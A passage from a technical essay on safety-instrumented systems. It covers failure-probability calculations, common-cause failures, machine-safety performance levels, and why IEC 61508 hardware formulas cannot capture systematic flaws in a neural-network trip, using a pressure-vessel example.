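| 2oo3 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 76% |
| 1oo3 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | over 99% |

A third channel in a 1oo3 arrangement makes the independent part about 150 times smaller but reduces the total by only a tenth. The shared part is proportional to LT, while the independent part is proportional to its square or cube, so the shared part is larger when the channels are reliable. For two channels on the vessel, the parts are equal when β is about 0.6 per cent. Lundteigen gives typical values of β from 1 to 10 per cent.

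Her worked example has three sensors in a 2oo3 arrangement, one logic solver and two valves, only one of which needs to work. Without common-cause failures, its PFDavg is about 0.00075. With β at 5 per cent for the sensors and 10 per cent for the valves, the figure rises to 0.0022, and common-cause failures of the valves account for more than half of that.

Common cause failures are rare, so estimating β takes a good deal of judgement. Data handbooks combine expert opinion with operating records. IEC 62061, the machinery standard, has a checklist that assigns points for measures such as separate cable routes, sensors based on different physical principles and analysis of past failures. A total of 35 or less gives a β of 10 per cent, and a total above 85 gives 1 per cent. For the vessel's two channels, reducing β from 10 to 1 per cent raises the RRF from about 2,200 to about 14,500, which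 moves it from the SIL 3 band into the SIL 4 band.

The basic model also assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, although it may disable only two out of three. The PDS method corrects for this by multiplying the shared term by a factor that depends on the arrangement. The factor is 1 for 1oo2. It is 0.5 for 1oo3, which still works if one channel works, and 2 for 2oo3, which fails if any two channels fail. The vessel's PFDavg with a 2oo3 arrangement would then be about 0.0005 instead of 0.0003.

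Engineers also disagree about what β should cover. Hauge and colleagues think common cause failures usually come from systematic failures, such as bad calibration, and want the calculation to include these as far as possible. The 61508 Association thinks operating and maintenance errors should be a separate class that the plant controls through procedures, and that they should not be expressed as a multiple of the hardware failure rate. Using such a multiple can give the wrong result. If a manufacturer halves a transmitter's failure rate, the model also halves the shared failures, although the technician is just as likely to miscalibrate both transmitters. But leaving these errors out makes the calculated probability of failure too low unless someone accounts for them elsewhere.

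Staggering the tests reduces the contribution from shared failures. If technicians test one channel in January and the other in July, a shared failure disables the trip only until the next test of either channel, because the trip needs only one working channel. This halves the average duration of a shared failure and roughly halves the PFDavg of the two-channel trip. Using different technology in each channel lowers β, but it is hard to establish by how much.

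A second channel would make up for tests that find only 90 per cent of the trip's hidden faults, even allowing for common-cause failures. The PFDavg over 15 years would be about 0.00064, an RRF of roughly 1,500.

### Common errors

The most serious errors usually come from the failure rates. Lundteigen compares the manufacturer's failure rates for the Rosemount 3051, a widely used pressure transmitter, with field data. The manufacturer gives 0.032 to 0.041 hidden dangerous failures per million hours. The PDS data handbook gives 2.0 for an average pressure transmitter in service, about 50 to 60 times as many. With yearly tests, the transmitter's own PFDavg would be 0.0088 using the handbook's figure and below 0.0002 using the manufacturer's.

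The vessel trip looks doubtful, because it would meet its PFD target only if its parts were much more reliable than average. Its assumed rate of 1.0 per million hours for the whole channel is only half the handbook's rate for a transmitter alone. A transmitter of average field reliability would leave 0.0012 of the PFD budget for the logic solver and valve combined.

Manufacturers' figures are low partly because manufacturers hear little from customers after the guarantee runs out and often exclude failures due to installation or use. Hauge and colleagues add that manufacturers may overestimate how many faults the diagnostics detect. If the vessel's diagnostics detected 30 per cent of dangerous failures instead of 60, the RRF would fall from 228 to 130. Failure rates in industrial databases can be too high, and The 61508 Association considers these databases conservative because they often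 include more than random hardware failures. Lundteigen advises using manufacturers' data to compare products and field data to predict how a trip will perform, which seems sensible.

Failure rates estimated from small samples also need caution. Lundteigen describes a group of 35 valves with one hidden failure in three years, which gives a best estimate of 1.1 failures per million hours. IEC 61511 calls for an upper confidence limit of at least 70 per cent instead. The association's method gives a limit of about 2.7 per million hours, more than twice the best estimate.

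Another error is to average RRFs instead of PFDs. This gives too much weight to the years with the lowest PFDs, so the result is always too high unless all the values are equal. For the trip whose tests miss a tenth of hidden faults, the RRF falls from 228 in the first year to 60 in the fifteenth. The number of missed demands depends on the PFD, which averages 0.0105 over the 15 years, so the true RRF is 95. Averaging the yearly RRFs instead gives 111, which makes the trip appear to pass.

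Analysts also mistakenly multiply the average PFDs of channels tested at the same time. For two channels this gives (LT/2)², or (LT)²/4, instead of the correct (LT)²/3. The product is too low because both channels' probabilities of failure peak together, just before the test. For three channels in a 1oo3 arrangement, it is only half the correct value. With β at 5 per cent, the mistake changes the vessel's two-channel total by just 2 per cent, because common-cause failures account for most of that total.

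The same mistake can matter more between protection layers. The LOPA for the vessel multiplied the relief valve's PFD by the trip's. If technicians test both during the same yearly shutdown, and the relief valve's PFD of 0.01 comes entirely from faults that build up between tests, the true combined PFD is a third higher than this product. The trip would then need an RRF of 133 instead of 100. Its calculated RRF of 228 is still enough, but a trip designed to just meet 100 would fall short.

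### Markov models and fault trees

The formulas so far assume identical channels and simple repairs. For more complicated systems, engineers can use a *Markov model*, which lists the states of a system and the rates at which it moves between them. The smallest example is the model of a channel that is either working or failed. A fuller model of one vessel channel has three states: working, failed with a detected fault, and failed with a hidden fault. A program calculates the probability of each state over time. At each proof test, it transfers the probability of the hidden-fault state to the detected-fault state, because the test reveals the fault and repair can begin.

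A Markov model can represent a shortage of repair crews, or a 2oo3 trip that switches to 1oo2 when one channel reports a fault. But the number of states grows quickly. A two-channel trip with six parts, each with three possible states, has 729 combinations. Analysts also get a wrong answer if they replace the yearly test with a continuous repair rate of 2/T for each channel. The model then gives (LT)²/4 for two channels, the same result as multiplying the averages.

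The formulas in IEC 61508 come from Markov analysis and related approximations. They multiply failure rates by mean down times, which are T/2 plus repair time for one channel and T/3 plus repair time for a pair. The 61508 Association complains that the standard gives no reasoning for this approach and that parts of the formulas cancel out. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, refer readers to Fares Innal's 2008 doctoral thesis for a fuller explanation.

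Lundteigen compared the IEC formulas with the simplified ones for channels that have ten detected failures for every hidden one, 8-hour repairs and a β of 5 per cent. For a single channel, the IEC formula gives 0.00447 and the simplified one 0.00438. For 1oo2, they give 0.000245 and 0.000242. She concludes that the simplified formulas are usually good enough, except where repairs take weeks or months.

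A *fault tree* starts from the failure of interest, such as "the trip does not shut the feed", and works back to the combinations of faults that would cause it. Combinations that contain no unnecessary faults are called *minimal cut sets*. The two-channel trip fails if any of the three parts in one channel and any of the three in the other have both failed, which gives nine pairs. Adding up their probabilities gives the same (LT)²/3 as before. Fault trees are most useful when channels share equipment. If both shutdown valves need air from the same supply to close, loss of air is a minimal cut set by itself, and it may be more likely than the other nine combined.

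Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using FTA*, warn of difficulties with some commercial fault-tree software. An analyst should at least check how a program handles averages. A program that multiplies the PFDavg values of individual parts will underestimate the PFD of channels tested together. It should calculate the probability of the overall failure at each moment and then take the average.

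For the vessel's single channel, the exact integral, the simplified formula and the version with 8-hour repairs agree to within 1 per cent. The usual threefold scatter in failure rates matters far more than the choice of formula. Hauge and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with different inputs to see how much the result changes, and noted in 2009 that process plants rarely did so.

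## Mean time to dangerous failure and functions in frequent use

A yearly proof test suits a trip that may wait ten years for a demand, but it does little for a machine guard that an operator opens every minute, because a hidden fault could injure someone long before the next test. Machine builders therefore rate such functions by how often they fail dangerously, usually starting from the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) of each channel. Their main standard is ISO 13849, whose current Part 1 dates from 2023. According to a summary by the German accident insurers' research institute, *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (DGUV, 2023), this edition applies only to functions with more than one demand a year and refers designers to IEC 61508 for the rest.

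### From failure rates to MTTFD

The vessel trip's MTTFD is the inverse of its constant rate of 2.5 dangerous failures per million hours, which includes both detected and hidden ones:

MTTFD = 1 / (2.5 × 10⁻⁶) = 400,000 hours, or about 46 years

Counting only the hidden failures would give 114 years, so anyone who compares two data sheets should check which failures each one includes.

The failure rates of a channel's parts add up, so designers who work with MTTFDs add the reciprocals:

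1/MTTFD = 1/MTTFD₁ + 1/MTTFD₂ + 1/MTTFD₃

Suppose the transmitter has an MTTFD of 190 years, the logic solver 571 and the shutdown valve 67. Adding their failure rates gives the trip's MTTFD of 46 years. A channel's MTTFD is always lower than that of its weakest part, and here the valve causes about two-thirds of the dangerous failures. A *parts count* adds the failure rates of all the components on a circuit board in the same way.

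At a constant failure rate, 28 per cent of trips with an MTTFD of 46 years would fail dangerously in their first 15 years and 63 per cent within 46. The rate doesn't stay constant for that long, so the MTTFD doesn't predict how long a trip will last. Similarly, thirty-year-olds in rich countries die at a rate of very roughly one in a thousand per year, which by the same arithmetic is a mean time to failure of 1,000 years. That figure describes the risk in a year of early adulthood, not in old age.

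### Parts that wear out

Contactors, door switches and pneumatic valves wear with use, so their failure rate rises with every cycle. The usual figure for such a part is its B10, the number of cycles by which a tenth of a population has failed. B10D counts only dangerous failures. If the part operates n times a year, a tenth of the population will have failed dangerously after a time

T10D = B10D / n

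ISO 13849 replaces the rising failure rate with a constant one that produces about the same number of failures by that date. One failure in ten parts over T10D is a rate of roughly 0.1/T10D, so

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × n) = 10 × T10D

Take a contactor, a heavy-duty relay, that cuts power to a packaging machine whenever someone opens the guard. Suppose this happens once a minute, 16 hours a day, 240 days a year, which makes 230,400 operations a year. If B10D is 1.3 million cycles,

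MTTFD = 1,300,000 / (0.1 × 230,400) = 56 years

But T10D is only 5.6 years, and the owner has to replace the contactor by then. The constant rate is a fair approximation only before heavy wear sets in, so the figure of 56 years holds only if the owner replaces the contactor on time.

Some manufacturers publish B10 without saying how many of the failures are dangerous. Designers used to assume that half were, which made B10D twice B10. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition lets them divide B10 by the actual share of dangerous failures if they know it. If the contactor's B10 is 650,000 cycles and only 20 per cent of its failures are dangerous, B10D rises to 3.25 million cycles and MTTFD to 141 years. The contactor is still due for replacement after 5.6 years, because the standard limits T10D to twice the time in which a tenth of the parts fail in any way.

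The formula is also unreliable for parts that rarely move. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the new Part 3 of the standard, advises against using it for parts that operate less than about once a month, because wear is not their main cause of failure. If the vessel's shutdown valve had a B10D of 100,000 cycles and moved twice a year, the formula would give an MTTFD of 500,000 years, but corrosion or dried-out seals would disable the valve long before that.

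### Performance levels

ISO 13849 rates a safety function by its *performance level* (PL), which corresponds to a band of PFH:

| PL | PFH, per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

Designers can estimate the level from a chart without calculating PFH. They place the MTTFD of each channel in one of three bands: low (3 to 10 years), medium (10 to 30) or high (30 to 100). The vessel trip and the contactor would both rate as high. Designers then work out the *diagnostic coverage*, the share of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect. The trip's coverage is 1.5 out of 2.5, or 60 per cent, which is the minimum for "low" coverage. High coverage starts at 99 per cent.

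The third input is the *category*, which describes the architecture:

| Category | Architecture | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|
| B | One channel, no diagnostics | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components, no diagnostics | c |
| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | d |
| 3 | Two channels, so that no single fault disables the function | e |
| 4 | As category 3, with high diagnostic coverage, and a build-up of undetected faults must not disable the function | e |

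In categories 2 to 4, the design must also score at least 65 points on a checklist of measures against common cause failures. The chart then assumes that 2 per cent of dangerous failures are common cause failures.

Suppose a machine builder used the vessel trip's hardware on a machine. One channel without diagnostics would have a PFH of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the band for PL c. But the programmable logic solver is a complex component, which category 1 excludes, so the design would be category B and reach only PL b. Two such channels with 60 per cent diagnostic coverage could be category 3. Machines rarely get proof tests, so a fault that the diagnostics miss may stay until the machine is scrapped, which the chart assumes happens after 20 years. Over those 20 years, each channel would have a hidden fault about 8 per cent of the time on average. A rough calculation that includes shared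 failures gives a PFH between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within PL d. The value depends on whether the diagnostics still stop the machine when the second channel fails.

The standard also caps the MTTFD a designer may claim for a channel at 100 years, or 2,500 years in category 4. A single channel at the 100-year cap is rated at 1.14 dangerous failures per million hours, slightly too many for PL d, however good its parts are. ISO says the cap is meant to make designers use redundancy and testing for the higher levels.

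Part 3, a technical report published in March 2026, gives formulas that designers may use instead of the chart. The formulas come from Markov models and allow for a mission time other than 20 years, a shared fraction other than 2 per cent, and two channels of unequal quality. Different methods still give different results for the same equipment. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite a Siemens emergency-stop example in which the button and its wiring have a PFH of 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ under ISO 13849 and 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ under IEC 62061. The figures differ by a factor of almost eight, although both are far below the limit for PL e.

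None of these calculations covers systematic failures. The standard handles them through separate requirements on design, software and management. IFA (2017), the same German institute, warns that excellent failure figures do not help if a designer neglects those requirements, and gives the example of a single voltage surge that disables two standard controllers at once. The software requirements in the 2023 edition include nothing specific to artificial intelligence. Lundteigen (2026) points out in *Machine safety* that the European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which replaces the current directive in January 2027, does address the safe use of AI.

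### Why PFD misleads when demands are frequent

Suppose the plant switches to batch production and the pressure in the vessel now reaches 14 bar 100 times a year. Suppose also the vessel has no relief valve, so every missed demand is an accident. Multiplying 100 by the trip's PFDavg of 0.0044, as before, gives 0.44 accidents a year, which is about 50 times too high. The trip develops a hidden fault only 0.0088 times a year, so there can be at most 0.0088 accidents a year if each one leads to a repair.

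The product is wrong because PFDavg is based on the fault staying hidden until the next yearly test, which is half a year away on average. About 50 demands would arrive in that time, and the product includes an accident for each of them, but the first burst vessel would lead someone to check the trip.

With a hidden failure rate L, a test interval T and demands that arrive at random at a rate d, the frequency of accidents is approximately

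L × [1 − (1 − exp(−dT)) / (dT)]

If demands are rare, this is close to L × dT/2, the demand rate times PFDavg. As demands become more frequent, the bracket approaches 1 and the result approaches L. At 100 demands a year the bracket is 0.99, because the yearly test finds only about one fault in a hundred before a demand reveals it. The frequency of accidents then hardly depends on the demand rate or the test interval, and PFH is the right figure. For a single channel whose detected faults cause no harm, PFH is L, here 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

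This ceiling depends on someone repairing the trip after the first missed demand, and ISO lists repair after a hazardous event among the assumptions behind its PFH formulas. The real vessel has a relief valve, so that repair isn't guaranteed. If the valve opens and the operators restart the batch without asking why the trip did not act, the trip could miss dozens of demands before the yearly test. It would then miss about 0.44 demands a year on average after all. With a PFD of 0.01 for the relief valve, the vessel would rupture 0.0044 times a year instead of 0.000088. Even the lower figure is about nine times what the company will tolerate, so the plant would need a better trip for batch production.

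The choice of figure also changes the trip's SIL. Its PFDavg of 0.0044 is in the SIL 2 band, but its PFH of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 and counts as SIL 1, because SIL 2 requires a lower value. Monthly proof tests would reduce PFDavg to 0.00037, which is in the SIL 3 band, but would leave PFH unchanged. For a single channel, PFDavg is PFH multiplied by the average time a fault stays hidden. The two SIL scales agree only if that time is 10,000 hours, which means a proof test every 2.3 years. A plant that tests more often gets a higher SIL from PFDavg than from PFH.

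Nothing physical changes at the official boundary of one demand a year. If demands on the trip rose from 0.9 to 1.1 a year, missed demands would rise only from about 0.0030 to 0.0034 a year, but switching from PFDavg to PFH at the boundary would lower the trip's rating from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

### When detected faults can be left out

The PFH of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ excludes the trip's 1.5 detected failures per million hours. Including them would raise it to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or one dangerous failure in 46 years. Designers can exclude detected failures under the safe-state assumption, but only if the diagnostics find the fault and the system reaches its safe state before the fault can cause harm.

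Suppose the vessel would rupture at 20 bar and the pressure rises by 0.1 bar per second. Once the pressure passes 14 bar, the trip has one minute to act. If the diagnostics check the transmitter every 10 seconds and the valve takes 15 seconds to close, the feed stops within 25 seconds even if the transmitter fails at the worst possible moment, so detected transmitter faults add nothing to PFH.

Slower diagnostics can still be good enough if demands are much rarer than checks. DGUV explains that category 2 tests must either run when a demand occurs and prevent the hazard, or run at least 100 times as often as demands occur. With 100 demands a year, the second option means a test about every 53 minutes. A test would find a detectable fault after 26 minutes on average, and a demand would occur before the test for about one fault in 200.

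Repairs also add to PFH if the plant keeps running without the trip. With 100 demands a year, the chance of a demand during an 8-hour repair is about 9 per cent, so detected faults would add 0.14 × 10⁻⁶ to PFH. With a demand every hour, a demand would occur during nearly every repair, and PFH would be close to the full 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

The diagnostics can also fail, and usually nobody notices until they are needed. In category 2, the test equipment must have an MTTFD more than half that of the channel it tests, or about 23 years for this trip. Equipment that only just met this limit and was never checked would be out of order for a third of a 20-year mission on average. A third of the failures counted as detected would then go undetected, and PFH would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

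In continuous mode, a fault can start the accident by itself. If the ordinary pressure controller were the vessel's only protection and it drove the feed valve open at 10 bar, the pressure would reach 20 bar in 100 seconds. Testing 100 times as often as demands occur does not help in this case, because every dangerous fault immediately creates a demand. Unless the diagnostics detect the fault and shut the feed by some other means within those 100 seconds, the fault counts fully towards PFH.

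## Why the hardware calculation does not cover a neural network

Suppose the company replaces the logic in the vessel's trip with a neural network. The network takes readings from a dozen sensors and shuts the feed when its output passes a threshold. Engineers trained it on recorded and simulated overpressures, froze the weights and installed it. Nobody has noticed that when the pressure rises slowly during a cold start, the output stays below the threshold and the feed stays open. Four in every thousand real overpressures happen this way.

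The transmitter, the valve and the processor that runs the network still wear out, and the hardware formula still works for them. Their PFDavg is 0.0044, as before. The flaw adds 0.004, which raises the total to 0.0084 and lowers the trip's RRF from 228 to about 119. The formula can't account for the added 0.004 because none of its inputs describes the network's weights.

### Failure rate, proof test and repair

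The formula LT/2 averages a failure probability that rises between tests. The flaw's contribution doesn't rise, because the flaw is in the weights from the first day. As long as the mix of overpressures stays the same, the network misses 0.4 per cent of them in both its first week and its tenth year.

Running hours are a poor substitute for a failure rate. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) cites a rule for accepting equipment on its service record, which requires three million failure-free hours for SIL 1. One vessel would take 342 years to accumulate those hours, and its trip would have to respond to only about 34 overpressures in that time.

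A proof test finds faults that have developed since the last test. If technicians raise the vessel to 15 bar every summer, the network shuts the feed every time, because it gets much the same readings and has the same weights. The test checks the sensors, the processor and the valve, but it can't reveal a flaw that shows only in cold starts. If the test included a cold start, it would find the flaw the first time, and repeating the test every year would add little.

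More frequent tests and a second channel therefore help much less than they do for hardware. The table assumes that both channels run the same network and that 5 per cent of hardware failures have a shared cause.

| Trip | RRF, hardware only | RRF with the network's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly tests | 228 | 119 |
| One channel, monthly tests | 2,740 | 229 |
| Two channels, yearly tests | 4,100 | 236 |

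However good the hardware, the flaw keeps the RRF below 250.

A neural network also can't be repaired the way hardware can. Replacing a failed transmitter with an identical one makes the trip work again, but an identical copy of the network has the same flaw. Engineers have to retrain the network, which produces a new design that may fail in other situations. Ordinary diagnostics don't detect the error, because the network's wrong output is the same "keep the valve open" signal that it gives in normal running.

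The hardware calculation does cover the processor that runs the network. The small pressure controller from the first section multiplied the rate of pressure rise by a weight of 4. If a memory fault changed that 4 to −4, the unit's output would fall from 0.8 to zero, and the controller would set the feed valve to 60 per cent open instead of 40. This is a random hardware failure. It has a rate, a routine memory check can detect it, and reloading the weights repairs it. According to a note in the 2025 draft of Part 1 of IEC 61508, the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs AI software, whatever kind of software it is. A "SIL 3" label on a processor for neural networks therefore gives a buyer no information about the network.

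The P_TIF term in the PDS method could include the missing 0.004, but the method provides no way to calculate that value from the neural network's weights.

### How IEC 61508 treats systematic failures

The network's flaw is a systematic failure. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) repeats the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure as one that can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar. The network will fail on every slow cold start until the engineers change its design.

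IEC 61508 has no formula for such failures, since their probability "cannot in general be quantified". Instead, a developer who meets all the requirements may treat the target figure as achieved. IEC bases these requirements on practical experience and judgement from industry. This is reasonable if software developed this way has rarely failed in service. But that experience comes mostly from software that people wrote line by line, so it is much weaker evidence for a claim about trained weights.

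The standard expresses the result as a *systematic capability*, from SC 1 to SC 4. IEC's draft of Part 3 describes it as a measure of confidence that a system meets its requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults. A SIL is what the safety function needs, while a systematic capability is what a component's developers have achieved. The vessel's trip needs an RRF of at least 100, which is on the boundary of SIL 2, so its transmitter, logic and valve would each normally need SC 2. For the software, SC 2 means that the developers used methods rigorous enough for SIL 2 under the standard, not that the software fails once in a hundred demands.

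Part 3 lists these methods in tables, stage by stage, and grades them by level. Three of them show why trained weights fit badly.

The first is a traceable specification. Each requirement should lead to part of the design, part of the code and a test. In the ordinary trip, "shut the feed above 14 bar" leads to one comparison in the program. The network's requirement is closer to "shut the feed when an overpressure is developing", and thousands of labelled examples define what that means. ISO/IEC observe that data drive the development of such systems more than a specification does. An engineer can trace a requirement to the examples and the tests, but not to particular weights, because nearly every weight affects nearly every output.

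The second is code review. A reviewer reading the ordinary program can spot a setpoint of 41 bar where the specification has 14. The network's program only multiplies, adds and replaces negative totals with zero. It may be a few dozen lines long and entirely correct, and a reviewer who checked every line would still miss the cold-start flaw, because that flaw is in the network's numbers.

The third is structural coverage, the share of a program that the tests execute. The ordinary trip has two branches, one above 14 bar and one below, so two tests cover it and leave no instruction untested. A single input can execute every line of a typical network. Testers could instead try to cover every combination of units at zero and units above zero, but 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations (about 10³⁰). They could also check only that each unit rises above zero at least once, which takes few tests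 but provides little information about the outputs.

The draft of Part 3 has an annex on data-driven systems, in which data determines the behaviour of fixed software. Treating a network's weights as configuration data doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can say what the weight of 1.5 in the pressure controller should have been. With a configured setpoint of 14 bar, a reviewer can compare the value with the specification.

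The current edition, from 2010, also lists AI in its table of methods for software architecture. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) takes this to mean that the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and verify. Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens's rail business and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, read the entry more narrowly. It concerns "fault correction", meaning AI that responds to faults in the control system, and they argue that a network that performs the control task itself is a different case. The standard's explanation supports them, since it describes AI for maintenance and fault forecasting, with rules that engineers might derive directly from specifications. But the narrow reading helps a developer little, because the network would still have to meet the requirements on specification,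 review and testing.

The same applies where a standard doesn't mention AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* names ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, as the only safety standard its authors know of that allows AI. The reason it gives is that ISO 26262 doesn't mention AI. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes how that standard also grades software methods by how strongly it recommends them at each level.

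### Whether software can have a failure probability

Some engineers consider a failure probability for software meaningless. They argue that software doesn't decay and that the same input always gives the same output. A program either contains a fault or it doesn't, so the only possible probabilities are zero and one.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers at City University in London, reject this conclusion, as does Peter Ladkin, another specialist in system safety. They accept that the software is deterministic. The randomness comes from the demands, because nobody knows which one will arrive next. The vessel might face four kinds of demand:

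| Kind of demand | Share of demands | Network shuts the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Control valve driven open | 0.700 | Yes |
| Blocked outlet, warm vessel | 0.270 | Yes |
| Blocked outlet, cold vessel | 0.026 | Yes |
| Slow rise during a cold start | 0.004 | No |

Let Q(x) be the probability that a demand is of kind x, and let f(x) be 1 if the network fails on it and 0 if it does not. The probability that the network fails on the next demand is

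p = Σ Q(x) × f(x) = 0.004

Every f(x) is zero or one, as the sceptics say, but p can have any value in between. In practice, x would be one exact sequence of sensor readings and the sum would cover an enormous number of them, but the same reasoning applies.

The argument seems right to me as far as it goes, but the sceptics are also right that p does not depend on the network alone. At a colder site where slow cold starts make up 2 per cent of demands, p would be 0.02 with the same weights, and the trip's RRF, including hardware failures, would drop to about 41. Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions, such as how corrosive the gas is, but handbook data usually give engineers a starting estimate. A supplier can publish a rough failure rate for a transmitter, but can't publish a PFD for a network without also stating the *operating profile*, the probability distribution of demands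 that the figure assumes.

Failures of this kind also come in clusters. Suppose a company runs 1,000 identical vessels, each with one demand every ten years. It should expect 100 demands a year, of which 0.4 are missed. There may be no missed demands in a mild year, while one very cold week could produce several. The average is still correct, but treating the demands as independent underestimates the chance of several missed demands in one week.

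Defining a probability doesn't provide a way to estimate it. In the example, p is easy to calculate only because the table lists the flaw. In a real plant, nobody would know that row existed, and a network that misses 4 overpressures in 1,000 would probably pass a test with 50 overpressures. The IEC's phrase "cannot in general be quantified" is compatible with this, because it refers to what engineers can estimate and doesn't imply that the probability has no meaning.

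#### A share of the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe reach a similar practical conclusion with a less convincing argument. They treat ordinary software as deterministic, with systematic errors that good development makes negligible. They argue that a learned model is a statistical model fitted to data, so its decisions are partly random and it should be given part of the budget for random dangerous failures. If the vessel's hardware uses 0.0044 of the permitted 0.01, that leaves 0.0056 for the network.

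They illustrate this with a classifier that compares one number with a threshold. The number follows a normal distribution in each of two groups, and the overlap gives the probability of error. On the vessel, suppose the network's output for real overpressures averages 8 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the trip shuts the feed above 4. The probability of a missed overpressure is then

Φ((4 − 8) / 1.5) = Φ(−2.67) ≈ 0.004

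where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 1.5, the answer would be 0.023. The result depends on the far tail of the distribution, where an engineer has the fewest examples. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic for this reason, since it assumes that the form of the distribution is known.

The calculation also works for a hand-written threshold, because the randomness is in the number the classifier receives. A frozen network of the simple kind used here is as deterministic as any other program. Training adds another uncertainty, since a different sample of data would have produced different weights, but once frozen, the weights don't change from one demand to the next.

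A better reason for giving the network a share of the budget is that the developers of a network that reads a dozen sensors usually expect it to make some mistakes, and their own tests often show some. A programmer writing a 14-bar comparison, by contrast, can aim for no dangerous faults and has a fair chance of succeeding. Leaving the network's mistakes out of the PFD would give the vessel's trip a calculated RRF of 228 when the real one is 119.

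Braband and Schäbe consider the fit to the training data acceptable if the network classifies 100 per cent of those data correctly or if there is a good calculation of the error probability. The first criterion is weak because a large network can fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on a cold start unlike any of them. They also cite a theorem that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. They stress that the training data must represent the conditions of use, which matters more for the vessel than the size of the network.

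### What the standards cover in 2026

TR 5469 was ISO and IEC's first attempt to connect their functional safety standards with AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) adopts it unchanged in India. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC acknowledge in it that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid its use.

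One of the two ways the report sorts AI is by *technology class*, which depends on how far existing methods work. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) summarises the scheme: developers can build and review class I technology fully with existing techniques, class II only partly, and class III not at all. The same architecture could fall into different classes. The small pressure controller has two inputs, so a computer could check it at 400,000 combinations of pressure and rate of rise in seconds. A network with a dozen inputs at 100 levels each has 10²⁴ combinations, which is too many to check.

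The *usage level* depends on what the AI does. The six levels range from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it. Levels in between include AI tools that help engineers develop a safety function and AI that influences one indirectly. The network in the vessel's trip is at level A1. As the ordinary pressure controller, it would be further down the scale, but it would be at D only if the plant kept it separate enough from the trip.

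In the hydrogen project, an AI predicts how leaked hydrogen will spread in a confined space and shows operators the result, while an independent system with a conventional logic solver performs the emergency shutdown. The developers place the AI at level D and note that this also lets them update the model during operation. That level looks reasonable for the automatic shutdown. But if a plant also claimed risk reduction for the operators' response to an alarm, level D would be hard to defend, because misleading predictions could make that response worse.

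Neither the class nor the level provides a PFD. For technology that cannot comply with existing standards directly, TR 5469 suggests that developers select the properties the system needs and set acceptance criteria for its data, its training and its operation. The choice of properties depends on the application.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to develop this into fuller guidance. According to BSI, a joint group from the AI committee and the IEC's functional safety committee is writing the series. It will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a design tool. The series is still in draft. The comment period for Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

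IEC 61508 itself is further along, with Part 3 of the third edition reaching the final-draft stage on 1 June 2026, according to an IEC entry in Albania's national catalogue. The final vote on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026, but the catalogue that gives this date still lists both as in development. The published edition is still the one from 2010.

The 2025 drafts of the two parts disagree about which AI they cover:

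| Technology class | Draft of Part 1, general requirements | Draft of Part 3, software |
|---|---|---|
| I | Covered | Covered |
| II | Covered, together with TS 22440 | Covered |
| III | Only the hardware that runs it | Covered |

The general requirements would thus not cover a class III network in the vessel's trip, but the software requirements would. The narrower scope probably applies, because IEC intends Part 3 for use only together with Parts 1 and 2. The mismatch may also be an editing error. The draft of Part 1 refers to three numbered definitions of the classes, but in IEC's draft of Part 4, the last of those numbers is the definition of "direct verification", a term for checking software tools.

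The published summaries of the final text don't settle the matter. The Part 1 summary still mentions a clarification about software technology classes but doesn't give the wording. The Part 3 summary no longer lists AI among the main changes. The 2025 draft of Part 3 only referred to outside guidance on AI, so even "covered" did not mean that the draft contained methods for checking weights. A company that wants to put a class II network in a trip would depend on TS 22440, which it can't yet buy in finished form.

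The European Union's Machinery Regulation doesn't set a limit on the failure probability of learned safety components. As adopted in 2023, it requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", which may or may not include a network with frozen weights. It also prohibits such control systems from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. If a manufacturer used a network to detect a hand inside the guard of a packaging machine, the assessor would still need a reason to believe that the network misses few enough hands.

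## Defining a demand and a failure for a learned controller

The formula for a network's failure probability, p = Σ Q(x) × f(x), can give almost any answer until engineers define x, f and Q. In the vessel example, x was a kind of overpressure, f was 1 if the feed stayed open, and Q came from a table. In a real project, engineers have to decide whether x is one set of sensor readings or a whole overpressure event, how wrong or late an action must be to count as a failure, and where the probabilities Q(x) come from.

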